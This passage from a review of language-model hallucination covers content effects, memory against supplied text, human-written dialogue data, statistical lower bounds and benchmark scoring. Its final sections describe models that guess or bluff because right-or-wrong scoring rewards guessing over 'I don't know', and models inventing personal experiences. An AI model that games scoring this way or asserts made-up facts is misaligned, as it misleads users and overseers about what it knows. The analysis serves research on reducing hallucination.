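Each term is the model's accuracy on arguments of that kind, where "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. An effect of 0 means the truth of the conclusion makes no difference, and 1 means it fully determines the answer. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it judged 100% of valid arguments correctly if the conclusion was true, but 60.9% if it was false. For invalid arguments, the figures were 67.5% with a true conclusion and 98.0% with a false one. The content effect was therefore ½ × (0.391 + 0.305) = 0.348. It fell to 0.096 when the model reasoned step by step. In Qwen3-14B, which its developers trained to produce long chains of reasoning, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

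Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a possible mechanism inside the models. They calculated a direction representing "valid" in a model's internal space by subtracting its average internal state when it judged arguments invalid from its average when it judged them valid. They calculated a "true" direction the same way from judgements of single statements. The cosine similarity of the two directions averaged between 0.53 and 0.64 (1 means they coincide and 0 means they are unrelated), compared with no more than 0.13 for two control concepts. Adding the "true" direction could change a model's verdict from invalid to valid. Models in which the two directions were more alike tended to have larger content effects.

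This helps explain attestation bias without assuming that the model has memorised any exact sentence. If a model represents "this is true" and "this follows" in similar ways, having memorised a hypothesis as true will push it towards answering "yes". But step-by-step reasoning nearly removed the effect on syllogisms, which have a small number of fixed forms. It is less clear whether it works as well on everyday verbs, where there is no rule to apply. The problem was still open enough in 2026 that a shared task on syllogisms, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), lowered a system's score if believability affected its answers.

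### Supplied documents against memory

Users more often ask a model to answer from a document than to judge whether one sentence entails another. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer from a document, using the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They wrote 12 questions about each article, then made ten fictional versions of it by replacing names, dates and numbers while keeping the structure. For instance, a question about the Apollo programme became the same question about an invented programme.

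All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, at 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the invented ones, but its error rate still rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. More reasoning did not close the gap. In GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points with low reasoning effort and 4.4 points with medium or high effort.

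However, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' errors on the reasoning questions matched the answer for the real article. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar content helps a model reason, and that directly recalling the stored answer is not the main way it fails. This seems to conflict with McKenna and colleagues' finding that memory produced many wrong answers. But the invented articles contain none of the original names, so if models use names to retrieve memories, a low rate of remembered answers would be expected.

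Articles with only some names and numbers replaced are a better test of conflict between memory and the text, because real names remain next to invented facts. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced items rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. A mixture of real and invented facts was therefore harder than a wholly invented article, which suggests that memory does interfere when something in the text triggers it.

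Fouilhé and colleagues tested models on prompts whose text contradicted memorised facts, and found that whether models followed the text or their memory depended heavily on the prompt. On prompts about capitals, the 31 models answered from memory 30% of the time on average. Larger models gave remembered answers more often, partly because small models had not learned some of the facts. In 17 models, remembered answers were also more common for frequently mentioned countries, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on very large corpora may store even rare facts firmly, or that the general word counts used in the study may not match Qwen's training text.

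Changing how the prompt asked for the capital had an even larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives the largest change as 80. A coherent passage that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to repeat it. A paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question also made the larger Pythia models more likely to repeat it, but had the opposite effect in many other models. A single figure for how much a model relies on its memory therefore means little without the exact prompt.

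Whether Warsaw (true but unsupported) or London (supported but false) is the worse answer depends on what the user wants. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that models did worse on tasks that called for answers from the supplied text when that text conflicted with their memory, and worse on tasks that called for answers from memory when the text was misleading. Only tasks that required no knowledge of the world were unaffected.

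## Unsupported answers in human-written dialogue benchmarks and their amplification

A model may ignore a supplied text because it is answering from memory, or because it learned from conversations in which people ignored the text they were given. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, examined three collections of conversations in which people were meant to discuss a supplied text. They found that most of the human responses contained something the text did not support, and that models fine-tuned on these conversations often produced unsupported content at a higher rate. They counted unsupported statements whether or not they were true.

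### How crowdworkers wrote the conversations

All three collections are in English and were written by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) introduced the first, Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW). One worker plays a curious "apprentice" and the other a knowledgeable "wizard". Before each of the wizard's turns, a search program shows the wizard Wikipedia passages that the apprentice cannot see. The wizard picks one sentence to base the reply on, or chooses "no sentence used". Dinan and colleagues told wizards not to just repeat the passage, and to make the information fun and engaging if possible. They noticed that the 22,311 conversations mixed facts with personal feelings.

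The conversations in the second collection, CMU-DoG, are about films. *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (2018) describes how its creators divided the key information from each of 30 films' Wikipedia articles into four sections, one with basic facts and three on important scenes. Workers could choose between films so that they would care about the conversation. They either tried to persuade their partner to watch the film or discussed the text with them. According to *A Survey of Document Grounded Dialogue Systems (DGDS)* (2020), the partner could see the text in some conversations but not in others.

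For the third collection, TopicalChat, workers received facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles on various topics. The two workers sometimes had the same material and sometimes different material.

Workers had good reasons to go beyond the text. Someone trying to make a film sound appealing will probably offer an opinion, and a wizard who has to be engaging may mention a hobby.

### Labelling the responses

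Two linguists labelled 200 randomly chosen human responses from the training set of each collection, giving each response one of five labels. Dziri and colleagues had already removed the WoW responses for which the wizard had not selected a passage, so these do not inflate the results.

| Label | Meaning | Example from WoW |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The source supports everything in the response | The wizard says that dragons feature in the myths of many cultures, as the source does |
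| Hallucination | The source does not support the response | The source is about time-travel stories, and the wizard names a favourite one |
| Partial hallucination | The source supports only part of the response | The wizard agrees with a remark about how people portray romance, then paraphrases the source on love |
| Generic | The response is vague and conveys no facts | The wizard asks whether the apprentice is a fan of hard rock |
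| Uncooperative | The source supports the response, but it does not fit the conversation | The apprentice cannot find a job, and the wizard replies with a definition of marketing |

The linguists also recorded the conversational function of each response. The two most important categories are disclosure, which covers opinions, feelings and personal experience, and edification, which covers objective information. The others are advice, confirmation, questions and acknowledgements.

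The linguists agreed closely on the five labels. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.83 and 0.89. Four crowdworkers then labelled another 4,000 responses from WoW, which has the shortest source texts (27 words on average, compared with 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat). Their agreement was 0.75.

### From human responses to model responses

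Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL on each collection. GPT-2 is a next-word model that OpenAI released in 2019. DoHA processes the source text and the conversation separately. CTRL is GPT-2 with control tokens that steer it towards objective, supported responses. The same two linguists labelled 200 responses from each model. The table shows the percentage that were wholly unsupported and the percentage that were wholly or partly unsupported.

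| Responses by | WoW, wholly | WoW, total | CMU-DoG, wholly | CMU-DoG, total | TopicalChat, wholly | TopicalChat, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 66.5 | 46.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 81.2 | 75.5 | 81.5 | 70.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 68.5 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 53.0 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 36.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 48.5 | 65.2 |

Amplification is the difference between the model's share and the share in its training data:

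amplification = model's share − human share

For GPT-2 on WoW, the rise is 81.2 − 62.0 = 19.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 31%. The share of responses without any hallucination halves, from 38.0% to 18.8%. The rise is 15.0 points on CMU-DoG and 15.1 on TopicalChat.

Dziri and colleagues describe these three figures as increases in "full hallucination", but they match the totals. The share of wholly unsupported responses rose by 46.3 points on WoW, 14.1 on CMU-DoG and 23.7 on TopicalChat. On WoW, people mostly combined source material with something of their own. These mixed responses fell from 42.3% among people to 15.2% in GPT-2, which had learned to add material better than it had learned to use the source.

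With only 200 responses in each sample, some of the differences could be due to chance. The standard error of a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, is

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/200 + p₂(1 − p₂)/200]

For GPT-2 on WoW, the standard error is 4.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10.6 to 27.8 points for the amplification. The intervals are about 6.5 to 23.5 points for CMU-DoG and 6.4 to 23.8 for TopicalChat. GPT-2 therefore almost certainly hallucinated more than people did, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

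The evidence for amplification is weaker for the other models. DoHA's rise of 14.1 points on TopicalChat is clear, but its rises of 6.5 points on WoW and 6.0 on CMU-DoG are within the margin of error of about 9 points. CTRL's share rose by only 0.5 points on CMU-DoG and 1.3 on TopicalChat, and fell by 26.0 on WoW. Only four of the nine comparisons show clear amplification, three of them for GPT-2. The paper's conclusion that the models amplify hallucinations, with CTRL on WoW as the only exception, is too broad.

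Although CTRL improved on WoW, the linguists labelled 42.0% of its responses uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the human ones, mostly because it copied large parts of the source without adapting them to the conversation. Only 19.5% of its responses were both supported and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of the human ones.

### Opinions, true facts and invented hobbies

Over half of the hallucinations in the human-written responses were disclosures: 50.9% in WoW, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. If each response had only one such label, leaving out disclosures would reduce the unsupported share to roughly 25% to 30% of all responses, though some responses combine an opinion with a fact. The remaining hallucinations include facts that the worker happened to know.

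These human responses are not necessarily mistakes. In one WoW conversation about surfing, the wizard claims to love the sport, which may well have been true, but the same sentence is false when a model learns to write it about itself. When a user asked about cinematography, GPT-2 wrote that it had been doing photography for over 15 years. GPT-2 and DoHA mainly hallucinated personal claims like these, while CTRL, which had been trained to avoid pronouns, mostly added objective information.

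The share of human responses labelled as hallucinated also depends on who labels them. The crowdworkers found hallucinations in 74.4% of WoW responses, 12.4 points more than the linguists did. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, so the two groups probably applied the labels differently. This affects the amplification figures less than the shares themselves, because the same linguists labelled both the human and the model responses.

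### What caused the rise

The human responses came from each dataset's training set, and the model responses from its test set. The comparison therefore shows that a model produces more unsupported responses than its training data contains, but not that it does worse than people in the same conversations. About half of the original WoW test set covers topics absent from the training set, so some of GPT-2's extra hallucinations may come from unfamiliar topics. Labelling the human responses to the same test prompts would have ruled this out.

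Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes for amplification, but they did not test any of them:

- During training, a model always continues from words that a person wrote. When it generates text it continues from its own words, so an early error can lead to more.
- The training penalty forces a model to give some probability to every human response, including the unsupported ones.
- Choosing words at random may lead the model away from a supported response that it considers most probable.
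- The model may have picked up biases from internet text in pre-training.

The sampling method could also have caused amplification. The researchers used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6, which draws each word only from the most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.6. Suppose that 62% of human responses begin with "I", and that a model has learned this proportion exactly. "I" passes the threshold on its own, so the model will begin every response with it. If such openings usually lead to personal remarks, the model will make more of these remarks than people did. Sampling from the full set of probabilities would show how much the threshold contributes to amplification.

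### Reference texts in summaries and sports reports

Researchers had already found unsupported material in human-written texts for other tasks. Maynez and colleagues studied XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which each summary is the sentence the journalist wrote to introduce the article. These sentences often contain information that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material in 76.9% of the human-written summaries, compared with 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries from four models.

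This comparison is cleaner than the one for dialogue because people and models summarised the same articles. It shows little or no amplification overall, though the types of hallucination differ. The models added outside material slightly less often than the journalists did (63.3% to 71.5% of summaries, against 73.1%), but misrepresented material from the article more than twice as often (16.9% to 19.9%, against 7.4%). Journalists rarely misrepresented the article, so the models cannot simply have learned this error from them.

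Maynez and colleagues assumed without checking that the journalists' additions were true, whereas the models' additions were mostly false. The models may have learned that a summary should contain extra details without having the knowledge to get those details right. Later experiments on fine-tuning with unfamiliar facts test this possibility more directly.

Sports reports have a similar problem. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) paired tables of basketball statistics with written accounts of the games. Fans wrote one set of accounts, which often discussed things that were not in the tables, and every model did badly on it. The paper therefore concentrated on RotoWire, a set of reports by professional writers.

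Even there, crowdworkers who compared sentences with the tables counted an average of 2.04 supported and 0.70 contradicted facts per human-written sentence. The tables therefore contradicted about 26% of these facts, compared with 32% to 58% for the models. The human figure is probably too high, since a program that extracted facts from the human-written reports found that 92% matched the tables. The tables may also contain errors. In an example from Wiseman and colleagues, the report has the Atlanta Hawks beating the Miami Heat 103–95, but the table gives the Heat 103 points and the Hawks 95.

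Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, estimated that about 40% of the content of the RotoWire reports has no basis in the tables. In a sample of 30 reports, 44% of the unsupported statements were about past performance, such as a player's recent average, and 21% were about the schedule. One report mentions that Dwight Howard had missed 11 games with a knee injury, which a table of statistics for a single game could not show.

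Wang then removed most of the unsupported sentences and retrained three existing models without changing anything else. The share of extracted facts that matched the tables rose by an average of 2.7%. This measure excludes statements about things not in the tables, so it cannot show whether the models invented fewer injuries. The increase does suggest that unsupported sentences in training also make models worse at reporting the numbers they are given.

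### Rewriting the human responses

If human-written examples teach models to hallucinate, correcting the examples should reduce the problem. In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had ten trained crowdworkers rewrite part of WoW. They replaced unsupported statements with information from the source, in their own words. If the source did not answer a question, the wizard had to say so and offer something relevant from the source instead. The wizard also had to speak as a bot, so in the conversation about surfing it now says it cannot surf and then describes what a surfer does.

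The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's responses. They also changed 28.1% of the other speaker's so that the conversation still made sense. Three new workers checked 500 of the rewritten responses and judged 94.4% of them faithful to the source.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned T5, a pre-trained model from Google, on either the original WoW or the rewritten version, which was about a third of the size. Three people judged 200 responses from each model. The table shows the percentage they considered hallucinated. In each row, the first model was trained on the original human responses for that collection.

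| Test conversations | Trained on original responses | Trained on FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8 | 23.2 |
| WoW | 48.0 | 24.2 |
| TopicalChat | 71.4 | 41.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4 | 48.4 |

An automatic classifier showed an even larger improvement on the FaithDial test, from 46.5% to 4.3%. But Dziri and colleagues had trained this classifier on their own data, which included rewritten responses as examples of faithful ones, so it may partly respond to the style of the rewriting. It also missed most of the hallucinations that people found in the responses of the model trained on FaithDial, so the human judgements are better evidence.

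The experiment is the best evidence that human-written examples affect how often a model makes unsupported statements. The starting model was the same, and the improvement extended to two collections that the workers had not rewritten. Generic responses fell from 2.2% to 1.4% on the FaithDial test, so the model did not improve by being vague. On TopicalChat and CMU-DoG, however, the judges found its responses somewhat less cooperative than those of models trained on the original data.

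Besides removing unsupported statements, the rewritten conversations trained the model to identify itself as a bot and to admit ignorance. In a sample of 45 conversations, 48% contained something that could not be answered from the source, and in those, about a third of the wizard's responses had been rewritten to acknowledge this. When asked about paramedics, a version of T5 trained on WoW claimed to be a nurse, while a version trained on FaithDial replied that it was a bot and could not be a paramedic. Since about half of the hallucinations in WoW were personal, much of the improvement may come from the model no longer inventing personal experiences. Counting these separately from unsupported facts would show how much.

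Another result suggests that the unsupported examples themselves contribute to hallucination. Loss truncation ignores training examples that the model predicts especially poorly, which are often the noisy ones. With the original WoW data, it lowered T5's hallucination rate from 55.8% to 42.5% without teaching the model a new persona.

Comparing T5 with its training data also complicates the claim about amplification. The workers found hallucinations in 71.4% of the original wizard responses they reviewed, so T5 trained on WoW hallucinated less often than its training examples did. After training on FaithDial, where only 5.6% of responses were hallucinated, T5 still hallucinated in almost a quarter of its responses, about four times as often as its examples. These comparisons are approximate because the judges and the samples differed. But the FaithDial result suggests that T5's hallucinations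 must also have causes other than hallucinated training examples.

### Newer instruction data

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and developers now also fine-tune models on instruction data, which pairs requests with suitable answers. Many of these requests come without a source, so an audit has to check whether the answers are true. *Evian* (2026), a method for auditing training examples that involve images, has a model score factual claims from 1 to 5 using its general knowledge. A claim that Paris is the capital of England can score no higher than 2. The method could easily miss a common misconception if the scoring model has learned it too.

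Models also write some of this data. For the Tajik chatbot described in *Soro* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 40,000 examples based on source material. Native speakers checked several hundred of them for factual errors, hallucinations and unnatural language. *Soro* reports a "low defect rate", which is too vague to compare with the figures for human-written dialogue.

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) traces a model's errors to its machine-written training data. Gemini 1.0 Pro had written the examples by filling in templates, and nobody had checked the facts. For each of four errors the fine-tuned model made, the researchers found the same kind of error in the training data. For instance, the model described a nonexistent Bachelor of Medicine at Stanford, and the training data described an MS in Data Science at Harvard Medical School, which the researchers also list as nonexistent.

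Four errors are a very small sample, and because they are matched to training examples by kind, a match is likely even if the model did not learn the error from those examples. One of the supposed errors in the training data is a Bachelor of Medicine at Oxford, but Oxford does award that degree, together with a Bachelor of Surgery, so the model may have applied a true statement about one university to another. Fine-tuning the same model on corrected answers, as in the FaithDial experiment, would better test whether the errors came from the data.

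## The statistical account: rare facts force errors and scoring rewards guesses

Training T5 on rewritten Wizard of Wikipedia conversations made it hallucinate less, but it still hallucinated about four times as often as the rewritten conversations did. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that even if a corpus contains no false sentences, a model that predicts it well must make errors about certain kinds of facts. In 2025, with Nachum and Zhang, they extended the proof and argued that such errors survive later training because most tests reward guessing.

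### Estimating how many facts a corpus leaves out

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 is a systematic fact. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to numbers it has never seen, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong.

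No corpus contains every arbitrary fact. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the same source gives a fact that the corpus lacks. Nobody can observe this directly, but I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

missing mass ≈ singleton rate = (facts that appear exactly once) / (all statements in the training data)

Suppose a tiny corpus has ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two other people get one statement each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. This estimates the missing mass because if we remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't include the same birthday. A new statement from the same source is much like the removed one, so it should have about the same chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the corpus.

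The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people, so it is 20% here even though two of the four people appear only once. A model may memorise both of those birthdays, but they still matter because they indicate how many other birthdays are missing from the corpus.

### Why a good predictor makes false statements

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements a model generates. They group statements that the model generates with about the same probability, and call the model calibrated if the statements in each group appear in real text, on average, as often as the model generates them.

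If a person's birthday isn't in the training corpus, a model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability is calibrated, because exactly one date is right and the corpus contains no evidence about which. But 364 of the 365 statements it might generate are false. The model could avoid these errors by never stating the birthdays of unfamiliar people. It would then underestimate how often such statements occur in real text, which training penalises.

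With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and miscalibration runs from 0 to 1. The proof relies on several conditions:

- The documents are independent samples from an unchanging source. Each contains at most one fact and no falsehoods.
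- The model generates text without a prompt.
- Possible falsehoods of the relevant kind far outnumber the facts.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and have the same expected frequency in real text.

The first two conditions mostly simplify the model's task, since real corpora contain falsehoods and real prompts can be misleading. But Kalai and Vempala concede that models might also hallucinate less in the real world than in their idealised one, for instance because real documents can contain several facts.

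The last condition, the assumption about expected frequencies, is harder to dismiss. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without it, one of the subtracted terms grows with the size of the corpus, so the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough. Many real facts also follow some pattern. If a person eats the same lunch every day, for example, a model could learn the habit.

Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody could prove a much higher minimum in general. They describe a program that memorises every fact in the corpus and outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate. It would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

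The bound does not explain some well-known hallucinations. Models are known for inventing academic references, yet most real references appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all these references. They also see no clear statistical reason for models to make statements that a source text doesn't support, because a program could check the output against the source and discard whatever doesn't match.

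### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues reach a more general result by comparing the task of generating valid statements with that of labeling a given statement as valid or as an error, which they call Is-It-Valid. They prove that a calibrated model that does badly at Is-It-Valid must also do badly at generating valid statements.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Half of the items in the classification test come from the training text, which contains only valid statements, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The result is

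err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that the model generates an error
- err_iiv is the share of test items that it labels wrongly
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements for each possible error
- δ is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

The derivation treats the two kinds of wrong label separately:

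1. Suppose the model labels an error as valid. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
2. Suppose the model labels valid statements as errors. These statements make up half as much of the test as they do of the training text. Doubling their contribution to err_iiv therefore gives the share of the training text that lies below the threshold.
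3. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is the same, give or take δ. Some of that output is valid, but each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors.
4. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

In the unfamiliar birthday example, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so every date is classified as an error. Only the correct date is misclassified, but it has half the weight in the classification test, so err_iiv is exactly 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The inequality then requires an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

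Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pre-training. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down by the same factor would lower the training penalty, and a model flexible enough to make that adjustment would learn to. The result also assumes that the training text has no errors and that there is a clear line between valid statements and errors. A version with prompts assumes that the mix of questions users ask matches the mix answered in the training text.

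Unlike the earlier bound, the inequality holds whatever causes the model to label statements wrongly. Rare facts are one cause, but a model may also be unsuited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The last two words are identical, so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and it must be wrong at least half the time if both sentences are equally common. A model that chose capitals by co-occurrence would have a comparable flaw. The inequality is therefore compatible with the co-occurrence account.

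### What a singleton rate of 20% implies

The 2023 bound gives no useful result for birthdays at 99% confidence. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, the term for facts and falsehoods is 300/364, or 0.82, which is more than a singleton rate of 20% can absorb. The version that Kalai and colleagues derive from the classification result is much tighter:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

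N is the number of training examples, and the 2 appears because "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer. Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements about birthdays, 20 million of which concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 20%, and the two middle terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model must give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. With the same singleton rate but only a million statements, the minimum would be less than 8%.

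Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models, which have only been through pre-training, should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. These errors concern people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't include, rather than people who appear in it once. In the example, 83% of the people in the corpus appear only once, and the model may know all of their birthdays. The 18% is an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so Einstein counts many times. The error rate could be far higher on questions about people picked at random from the population.

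### Changing the singleton rate in experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data whose singleton rate they could control. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a list using only the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and varied how often they repeated individual facts. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

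*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites these experiments as showing that new facts in the training set drive hallucination as the theory predicts. Hallucination did rise with the singleton rate, but the theory sets only a minimum for it, and miscalibration, which lowers that minimum, rose too. Lowering the singleton rate also reduced the number of different facts, because the number of statements was fixed. This gave a bigram model fewer chances to attach one film's director to another film's cast. Miao and Kearns found that models that use more of the preceding text hallucinate less on the same kind of data, so part of the error comes from the model.

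They then kept the singleton rate constant and made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to a few training examples. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved hallucination in some cases. Giving all the examples the same extra weight had no effect because their proportions stayed the same.

For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two versions each of T5 and GPT-2 on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. In one run, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. The smaller T5's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions about the biographies leveled off when the repetition began, whereas without repetition it kept improving slowly.

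The timing mattered, and in opposite ways for the two kinds of model:

| Repeated examples | T5 (both sizes) | GPT-2 (both sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | little change in hallucination | 8% to 10% less hallucination |
| Late in training | less hallucination | more hallucination |
| Both | little change | little change |

This result is consistent with the bound, because more miscalibration lowers only the minimum error rate, and the actual rate can still rise. But the result shows that miscalibration does not reliably reduce errors. GPT-2 is more closely related to current chat models, so its smaller improvement is a better guide to what they might gain.

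Some of the improvement may also come with a loss of variety, a risk Miao and Kearns acknowledge. A model trained ten times as often on certain true biographies will probably generate them more often. That would lower the share of false biographies when the model writes freely, but it would not help a user who asks about someone else.

Miao and Kearns see their results as challenging the common practice of removing duplicate documents from a corpus. But copying a document lowers the measured singleton rate without adding any missing facts. Because the copy is not an independent sample, the rate no longer estimates what the corpus leaves out. The study is also not fully independent of the theory it tests. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match Kalai's and Vempala's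 initials and affiliations.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers can fine-tune a model to decline questions it can't answer, so the singleton rate doesn't explain why finished chat models still make things up. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month order and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

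Their explanation is that developers judge models by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability c of being right, the expected score for guessing is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c

Abstaining scores 0. Since c is never negative, a guess never has a lower expected score than abstaining, and it has a higher one whenever it has any chance of being right.

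Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score for guessing becomes c − (1 − c)k, which is above 0 only if c/(1 − c) is greater than k. To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test should therefore set

k = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% confident then expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points from answering, while one that is 60% confident expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

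The table compares two imaginary models on a test of 100 questions. Both answer 70 correctly without guessing. One abstains on the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets six of them right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Score without penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Guessing | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

Several national exams in India penalize wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals to this practice. The first is to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. Without a stated threshold, a model that rarely guesses will do better under some penalties and one that often guesses will do better under others, but a model given the threshold can adjust to it. The second is to build the penalties into the tests that developers already compete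 on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the prominent tests continued to reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten well-known benchmarks to find out how common it is for scoring to reward guesses. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. Abstaining can earn some credit there, but perhaps less than a fair response that contains a hallucination. Four of the ten use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct and so reward bluffing even more.

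Kalai and colleagues criticize how benchmarks score answers, and their argument would hold even if every answer in the key were correct. Dziri and colleagues criticize unsupported text in dialogue benchmarks, which needs a different remedy. Rewriting the responses, as in FaithDial, removes bad examples but does not change the reward for guessing. Unsupported sentences would also remain in the training data if benchmarks only added a penalty for wrong answers.

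### Base models, abstention and the step from tests to training

The bound applies to calibrated pretrained models, which few people use directly. Later training changes calibration. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala point out that multiple-choice calibration differs from the calibration in their proof, but the change is still a reason not to apply the 20% figure to a chat model. They accept this limit. They present the bound as a reason further training is needed and deny that it makes hallucination inevitable.

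A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no factual errors. This is consistent with the theory, because such a model predicts its training text very badly. If 5% of the answers in the training text are "I don't know" and the model gives that reply every time, δ is 0.95, and the inequality no longer requires any errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful model of this kind, which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise abstains. On OpenAI's website, they answer the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by saying that models can abstain when uncertain. The proof rules out a model that makes no such errors and also matches the distribution of its training text.

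The claim about scoring is less well supported than the bound. The arithmetic shows that guessing raises the expected score, and the survey shows that this incentive is common, but neither measures how the incentive affects a model. It could affect a model through developers' choice of training methods, or more directly if developers use right-or-wrong marks as the reward in reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues say only that optimising models for these tests "may therefore foster hallucinations", and they report no experiment in which they changed the scoring and retrained a model. Experiments that reward abstention during training come closer to testing the claim.

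Even an effective penalty for wrong answers would prevent only errors made with low confidence. If a model wrongly gives Toronto a probability of 0.8 as the capital of Canada, it should answer Toronto on a test with a confidence threshold of 0.75. The same applies to a popular misconception that appears many times in the training text. Search engines reduce the number of questions that a model must guess at, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

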